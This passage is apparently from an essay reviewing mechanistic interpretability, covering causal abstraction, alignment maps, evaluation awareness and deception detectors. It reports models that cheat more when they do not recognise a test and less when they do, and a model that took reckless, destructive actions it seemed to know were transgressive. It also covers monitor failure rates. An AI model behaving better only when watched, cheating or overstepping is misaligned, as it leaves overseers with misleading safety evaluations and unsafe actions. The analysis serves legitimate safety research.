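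### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used the units as they were, the next was a linear map like the one Geiger, Wu and colleagues used, and the most complex were reversible neural networks, which can be run backwards to recover the original activations.

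The first experiment used a three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate there. With a reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the evidence for that conclusion disappeared. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

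The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical input, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text stops before the name of the person Kristi gives it to. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was 100% accurate even for models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

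They repeated the search on the largest model at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

| Alignment map | Accuracy of swaps over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly as the model learns the task, and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Eventually perfect |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip around step 1,000 |
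| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |

The result in the last row reflects the map more than the model, because before training the language model contributes little except activations that differ between sentences, and the map learns the rest of the task. The other rows are more encouraging because simpler and simpler maps are enough as the model learns, as we would expect if training moves the relevant information into a form that is easier to pick out.

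The complex maps did not always succeed. An algorithm that copies the first object to an inner variable stayed at about 50% in the pairs task, whatever the map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the map was too weak to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard such maps are to learn in practice, but that only partly explains the result, since maps of the same kind matched the other two algorithms almost perfectly.

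### Putnam's triviality argument

Philosophers had already raised this problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam, who had earlier used multiple realisation against reducing psychology to neuroscience, argued that every ordinary physical system implements every computation of a simple kind. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock, which changes slightly from moment to moment, passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also passes through A, B, A, B, so it seems to run the program.

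The usual reply is that the rock matches only one run of the program. If the program had received a different input, it would have done something else, and nothing guarantees that the rock would have changed to match. David Chalmers therefore required the parts of a physical system to correspond to the parts of the computation and to have the same causal relations. Causal abstraction makes this requirement exact, so Geiger, Harding and Icard propose it as an account of what it means to implement a computation.

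They recognise that the theorem revives Putnam's argument in a stronger form. If anything can count as a part, a system can match any algorithm for its task even when it has to respond correctly to an intervention on every part. The theorem does not support the claim about the rock, because it requires a network to keep its inputs distinct through every layer and be able to produce every answer, and we have no reason to think that a rock does anything similar.

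### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the map does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they matched variables directly to groups of units, without rotating or otherwise changing the coordinates.

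They first took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps would work perfectly, finding 159, with some for each algorithm. They then worked in the other direction and looked for circuits that could do the whole task alone. They found 85, each of which could be consistently interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways.

The number of interpretations grew quickly with network size. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

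Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but both could be correct, since a network may well compute the same intermediate result twice. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that using one more unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

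Training networks on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity to fit alternatives. These networks were tiny, and nobody can search a large model this way. But in a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so the problem does not seem to disappear as networks get larger.

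Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that explanations of the same network can disagree. Any explanation that works is enough if the goal is only to predict or control the network. But someone who wants to know whether the network produced "cannot fly" because it recognised a dog needs the explanations to agree at least about that.

### The stratification problem as a choice of map

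Kime argued that a concept level either collapses into the neural level or loses contact with it. Causal abstraction seems to avoid both outcomes, because the high-level model is much simpler than the network and experiments can still refute it. With unrestricted maps, however, no experiment on a network that meets the conditions could refute an algorithm that gets the task right. A link between the levels would always exist, so we would learn nothing about the network by finding one. The concept level would then lose contact with the neural level, as Kime feared, because links between them would be too easy to make.

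If the map is too strict, researchers may miss structure in the network. Someone who looked only at single units in the two-unit example would get 25% and conclude that the network had no category state. A map limited to rotations can also miss structure. Suppose a layer stores an animal's category as the distance of its activation vector from the origin, with dogs at distance 1 and birds at distance 3, and stores its colour as the angle, with the colours spread all the way round. No rotation puts the category in one coordinate and the colour in the other, but converting to polar coordinates does.

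When Geiger, Harding and Icard reviewed the evidence in 2025, nobody had found a clear case like this in a large language model, though they mention small networks that store symbols non-linearly. The lack of clear cases supports linear maps only weakly, because most researchers have searched with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma", in which dropping the assumption that networks represent features linearly leaves us with no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

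### Limiting maps to what the network can read

One response is to allow only maps that pick out something later layers could easily use. Each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so information that lies along a direction is available to the next layer, while information in a code where every coordinate identifies the whole image is not. This argument is good for the next layer but weaker for those after it, because several layers together can compute distances, angles and much else.

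Two papers try to specify more exactly which probes and maps to allow. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) concerns probes, which are small decoders that researchers train on a network's activations. It argues that the choice of axes, scale and origin for an activation space should not affect what a family of probes can find. Quadratic functions meet this requirement because they remain quadratic after such a change, but "any function of one unit" fails it. The principle therefore allows some non-linear probes but not all. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignment maps are not unique and restricts representations to linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a faint trace of "dog" that would need a lot of amplification does not count.

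Another possible limit is that swaps often push a network into states that no real input produces, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for dogs fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a point √2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found similar shifts with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

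A swapped activation that differs from natural ones does no harm if the difference does not affect later layers. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty did not lower the accuracy of the swaps.

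The penalty is sensible, but the theorem would probably still apply. If the network outputs "bird" with high confidence for one activation vector, it will normally give the same output for all of the uncountably many vectors very close to it. A free map could pair each new combination of codes with one of these nearby vectors. The swapped activity would then look natural, although the map would still have determined the answer.

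### Counting the map's complexity

Researchers could instead allow any map but treat a complex one as weaker evidence. Those who work with probes have argued for years about the same trade-off, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task on its own instead of revealing what the network represents. Some compare a probe's accuracy with how well it can memorise random labels. Others measure how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who use probes never settled on one solution.

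A simple control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and use the gain over that copy, rather than the score alone, as evidence. An eight-layer map scores about as well before training as after it, so its score is no evidence about what the model has learned. A linear map scores much higher after training, so its score is some evidence. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations for this reason, but they say they cannot justify the preference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

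### Testing the account on new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard interpret the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because each map would in principle allow someone to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should usually do more than account for a fixed list of observed answers. It should also let us predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and a map that depends on a lookup table cannot do that.

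Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. The maps had evidently captured something about the training names rather than a general way to find the order of any two names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead.

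*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how an account can fit every available input and still identify the wrong cause. In its example, a system has two inputs that are always equal, and its output depends only on the first. A high-level model that traces the output to the second input passes the formal test on these data but fails once the inputs differ. In the comments, one reader suggests that such an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, here that the inputs are equal. The author replies that the explanation misdescribes the mechanism even when the condition is met. The author is right if we want to know how the system works. Similarly, if every dog in the data is on a lawn, an account that wrongly traces the output to the lawn may pass every swap.

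*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise argues that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Even an experiment that changes a feature supports only a claim about that feature's average effect. A claim about what the network would have answered in a particular case usually needs more evidence. Separating several hidden variables typically takes several different interventions.

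For the account of dogs and birds, a researcher could learn the map from spaniels and sparrows and then test it on poodles and penguins. Testing on poodles would show whether the state covers dogs in general. Penguins would test the account itself, because under the simple model, copying a penguin's category into the run on a dog should produce "bird" and "can fly". If the network outputs "bird" and "cannot fly", the state contains something more specific than the basic category, and the model needs another variable.

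A less accurate high-level model is sometimes the better explanation. Suppose that a network treats foxes as dogs. A high-level model with the category "dog" predicts 98% of swaps correctly, while one with the category "dog or fox" might predict all of them. Under the second model, the network makes no mistake about the fox, because it correctly puts the fox in the category it uses. To say that the network mistook a fox for a dog, we have to prefer the first model, even though it fits slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the less accurate model may still explain more, for example if it is simpler or if further training would correct the error.

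## What an explanation in human concepts can claim about a model

Anyone can look at a photograph to check whether a network has mistaken a fox for a dog. It is harder to check the claim that a language model "represents deception" or "knows it is being tested", because people disagree about what a model would have to do to deceive anyone or to know anything. Whether such claims are true also matters more, because AI companies now make them in reports on how safe their models are.

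### A model that "knows it is being tested"

Developers test a new model in staged situations that give it a chance to misbehave. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise such a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

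In November 2026 Anthropic gave figures for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in its system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from a set of automated audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the tools showed no sign of the state. Scores from 2 to 5 cover faint signs of the state, and also cases where the state appears but has no visible link to the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

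To score that high, the model must treat the situation as a test internally and let this "shape a substantive choice". It could have recognised other tests without acting on that, so the 43% is not the share of tests it recognised. The main complaint in cheema's post is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

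### How strong is the evidence?

Hu and colleagues separate several inferences that researchers tend to conflate, and we can use them to grade a claim like this one. We might infer that the information is decodable, that the behaviour depends on it, that the state has a definite role, that several roles fit together in an organised mechanism, or that the result is stable across conditions.

To show that the information is decodable, researchers have to distinguish tests from ordinary use by reading the model's activity. Anthropic made such a claim about Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Researchers can't conclude this from the 43% for Mythos 5.2 alone, because every audit was a test. If the same procedure also gave high scores to 40% of ordinary conversations, it would be detecting something other than tests.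 Even a perfect decoder would not show whether the model uses the information. Activity in some brain regions, for example, carries information about an object's category but does not predict how people categorise it.

Experimenters can establish that an internal state is causally relevant by changing it and observing the model's behaviour. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers suppressed these features with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations as it runs. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic also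 tried inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The high scores for Mythos 5.2 are weaker evidence of causal relevance if they rest only on a judge's reading of the transcripts and internal states, since a state can accompany a choice without affecting it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that changed the input instead. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, was given a task that offered a chance to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and it used the sentence that had seemed most telling in an earlier experiment.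 The 27-point fall is still large, but the model could have taken the sentence as a hint to follow the rules, without concluding anything about whether the situation was real.

Several roles could also explain the same effect on behaviour, just as silencing a finch's song region stops the song without showing what the region does. The suppressed features in Sonnet 4.5 might mark tests, fake documents or discussions of AI safety. If they mark fake documents, they should be active when an ordinary user pastes in a fraudulent email and inactive in a test built from genuine emails. If they mark tests, the reverse should hold. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation first, then deriving what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged.

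One example of an organised mechanism comes from mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons in a motor area on each side of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently or depended on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the activity, and the connection between them allowed one to restore the other. A comparable result for evaluation awareness would show how the model combines different clues that it is being tested, and whether one state affects both what it writes about tests and how it behaves. The steering experiment doesn't settle whether there is one such state, because the suppressed features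 could affect the model's writing and behaviour by separate routes.

On stability, Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components implementing it changed. A stable account of evaluation awareness would have to predict behaviour in new kinds of test and in later versions of the model. The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is a reason not to assume that an account will do so. Measurement also affects every one of these grades. Results from activation patching, for example, can change with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score they use to compare outputs. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 depends on the tools, the judge and the cut-off at 6.

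There is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 has features that are related to suspicious content and affect its behaviour in some tests. The claim that the model knows it is being tested is stronger, because it gives those features a definite role.

### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

In these experiments, nobody had an independent description of the mechanism to compare with the results. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a system that people already understood. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and in early game consoles. Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction, decodes it, and changes the contents of small stores called registers, using adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas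 and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", but simulated only the start-up of each game.

| Method | Result | What engineers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each of the 3,510 transistors in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped one or two | Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, and none is specialised for a game |
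| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
| Average the activity in small areas | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The influence runs in both directions |
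| Reduce all the activity to six patterns over time | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals are real, but they do little to explain how the chip processes information |

If disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong but neither of the other two games tested, that is causal evidence that Donkey Kong needs the transistor. "Donkey Kong transistor" is still a bad description, because the label depends on which three games were compared, and a fourth might need the same transistor. A feature that changes a model's behaviour only in tests about blackmail could get a misleading label in the same way.

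Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some people at an early presentation accused Jonas of taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have many back-up circuits, change whenever they learn, and do not run separate software. Anthony Zador thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people already believed, and Christof Koch welcomed its "message of humility".

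Sejnowski is right that a method could fail on a chip and still work on a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that a large brain is far more specialised than the chip. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, behaves predictably and allows any experiment. Their results show that these methods are not sufficient in general, even with complete data.

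The implications for artificial networks are less clear. These networks learn, as brains do, but experimenters have the same full access to them as to the simulated chip. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using trained networks as test cases. It warns that testing methods only on systems with simple, known answers may favor methods that find the kind of simple mechanism researchers already expect. But without a known answer, researchers have no straightforward way to tell whether a method has worked.

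Jonas and Kording note that testing a proposed structure is easier than discovering one. Someone who already understood binary numbers might be able to find a chip's adder by controlling its inputs and outputs. Similarly, researchers who start with the right concepts may be able to find them in a model, if the model has them.

### Would a model share our concepts?

Some researchers expect models to learn many of the same concepts as people because the world makes those concepts useful. John Wentworth and David Lorell have a mathematical version of this view. Take several observations of an animal, such as the shape of its head, the sound it makes and the way it walks. A natural latent, in their terminology, is a hidden variable Λ that meets two conditions. Once we know its value, the observations give no further information about one another:

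P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

We must also be able to work out its value when any one of the observations is missing.

Suppose two observers make the same predictions about these observations, but one explains them with variable A and the other with variable B. If A meets the second condition and B meets the first, then B determines A. If it did not, some of the observations would still carry information about A given B, and therefore about the other observations, which the first condition rules out. If A and B both meet both conditions, each determines the other, so the observers can translate between their concepts.

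"Dog" doesn't quite meet the first condition. Among dogs, a curly coat on the head makes a curly coat on the tail more likely, because both depend on the breed, so a variable that includes the breed meets the condition better. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some shared concepts, but no reason to expect them at the basic level. It also assumes that the observers make the same predictions about the same observations, but a language model mostly reads about dogs rather than seeing them.

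Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a more empirical proposal in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how often the same items were close neighbours in both. Agreement rose as the language models became more capable, which supports the hypothesis, but it reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, so most of the structure was still not shared. In 2026, Nava and Wyart showed how a model could acquire a human hierarchy of categories from the statistics of word co-occurrence in text. This is evidence for shared concepts, though models may share them because people wrote the text and not because the structure of the world favours those concepts.

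There is also evidence that networks use patterns people don't. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them, such as by labelling a dog a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels, and it classified unaltered pictures correctly far more often than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that accompany cats in photographs, even though people cannot see them. If a unit responded to such a pattern, the label "cat" would fit its response to most photographs but misdescribe what it detects. Hu and colleagues cite more recent evidence, a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty whose title reports that category selectivity in the human brain is distinct from that in artificial networks.

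Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that people don't yet have from alien concepts, which people could not understand even with good explanations and tools. The first kind may only need to be taught. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples of them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related positions. John Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 that we cannot understand AI with our existing vocabulary, and proposed coining new words.

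Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability can succeed only if alien concepts are rare or unimportant. They call the conjecture that this condition holds the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true. The weak form may be enough for science, but it gives limited reassurance about safety, because a dangerous action could depend on the part that nobody understands. Describing that part in familiar words would make the problem harder to notice.

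### Are explanations already in the network?

The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that this is possible, with about as much effort as biologists have put into studying living things. Neither training nor natural selection favors systems that are easy to understand, but biologists have still found general principles in organisms. The aim was still distant in 2025, when *Unboxing the Black Box* described research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones, with a risk of "cherry-picked" successes. A complete account would be especially valuable for safety because it could support the claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, whereas a partial account can only show that researchers haven't found one.

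Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises to new cases contains a definite, though implicit, explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers have to extract. This explanation is made up of computations on learned representations. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, on a given set of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stricter requirement than matching the outputs. Suppose a network outputs twice the sum of two numbers. It might add them and then double the result, or double each and then add. Both explanations predict every output, but if the middle layer holds 5 when the inputs are 2 and 3, only the first matches the activations.

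In practice, researchers have to decide how to translate activations into steps, and with unrestricted translations almost any explanation can be made to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced accounts that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They propose comparing such accounts by a list of virtues. One of these is being hard to vary. An explanation E of data x has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

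log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation with a separate exception for every awkward case may predict the data well, but it loses on complexity. The score still depends on how researchers choose to measure complexity.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, choosing the level that suits what they want to explain, without treating any one level as uniquely real. The paper therefore doubts that feature splitting, where one dictionary has a feature for "dog" and another has a feature for each breed, is a sign of failure. Both dictionaries could be useful.

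This disagreement is only partial, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the user's concepts and purposes, and that researchers can interpret a network only at a given level of precision. For example, "dog" and "poodle" can both accurately describe the same animal at different levels. But even under pluralism, if two accounts contradict each other about the same step, at least one must be wrong.

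Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view implies that, for safety, a label should match the steps inside the model, not just predict its answers. But their definition applies to a particular set of inputs, so an explanation that is faithful on familiar tests may not be faithful elsewhere. It also applies only to the model, while an AI agent's actions may also depend on information in search tools, written notes or other models. Researchers could therefore explain the network correctly and still fail to predict what the whole system does.

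### Starting with a chosen concept

Researchers can work top-down by choosing a concept that matters and looking for it in the model, rather than reverse-engineering everything. For example, they might train a probe to distinguish true from false statements using the model's internal activity. Deception is an obvious target, but Williams and colleagues show how much the word implies. On a standard philosophical view, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. A model that writes fiction or makes a mistake may produce falsehoods without doing either. To distinguish deception from error, researchers would need evidence that the model has something like beliefs and intentions.

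Research on whether language models have beliefs shows how a label can imply more than the evidence supports. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. This philosophical objection led to better experiments, in which Marks and Tegmark tested generalisation on new datasets and intervened on the activations to see whether the outputs changed as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria that a state can meet to different degrees, making it more or less like a belief.

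A representation must also be able to be wrong, a requirement Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Swapping a category between two pictures tests for this. If a state represents being tested, putting it into an ordinary conversation should make the model act as it does in tests. This would be better evidence than only suppressing the state, because damage to many different parts can stop a behaviour, but few changes should make a model act as if a conversation were a test.

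Anthropic made a more elaborate claim about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. A feature for rule-breaking would be relevant evidence, but it might also be active when the model reads about someone else breaking rules. To support the full claim, researchers would have to show that the model applied that concept to its own current action.

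David Chalmers's propositional interpretability addresses this problem. Williams and colleagues report his point that talk of "features" obscures the difference between representing a thing and representing a fact. Features for "dog", "cat" and "chase" do not show which animal is chasing the other, or whether the model believes that the dog is chasing the cat, wants this to happen or is only reading a story about it. Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. One aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. Such a record would be more useful for safety than a list of active features, because it would distinguish the belief that a user will be harmed from the intention to harm them. It would also be easier to over-interpret, because an entry such as "believes this is a test" looks like a complete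 thought even if the evidence for it is only a few features that tend to occur in tests.

Developers would still need more than a correct label to decide what to do about a circuit. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information, but only the first is a good candidate for removal.

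### Accurate enough for the task

On the pragmatic view, a concept-level explanation is adequate if it helps researchers predict or control a model well enough for a particular task. They don't have to settle whether the model really has beliefs or whether "deception" is the exact content of a feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a version of this view in 2025, after earlier work aimed at fuller reverse-engineering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness as one of several virtues of an explanation, and note that researchers already test autoencoder features on tasks such as removing knowledge from a model and building more robust classifiers.

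How accurate an explanation must be depends on its use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring, control, prediction and "microscope AI" (studying a model to learn about the world) among the applications. A developer who wants to reduce a behaviour may need only a feature that reliably changes it. Someone who wants to learn about dogs from a vision model needs a much more accurate explanation. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world until independent evidence supports it.

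Monitoring shows both the appeal and the main weakness of the pragmatic view. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 deceptive conversations and 999 others, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore far too unreliable to justify saying that the model lied in that conversation. The detector is still useful, because reviewers need to read only 1,089 conversations to find most of the deceptive ones.

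Now suppose the model moves to a new kind of work and the detector catches only half of the deceptive conversations. It would miss 50 of them instead of 10, but few people would notice, because the total number of alarms would fall only from 1,089 to 1,049. Users who took the detector's label to mean "the model is deceiving someone" would read the lack of an alarm as evidence of honesty, although the test that justified the label covered only the old kind of work.

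A defender of the pragmatic view can reply that researchers should also test the detector on the new work. This is right when they can get examples with known answers, but they often can't get them before a new situation arises. Then they need another reason to expect the detector to keep working, which evidence about the feature's role can provide. There is some reason to expect it to work on new topics if the feature responds to a mismatch between what the model treats as true and its output to the user, but little if the feature responds to phrases that were common in the examples of deception, however well it scored on those examples.
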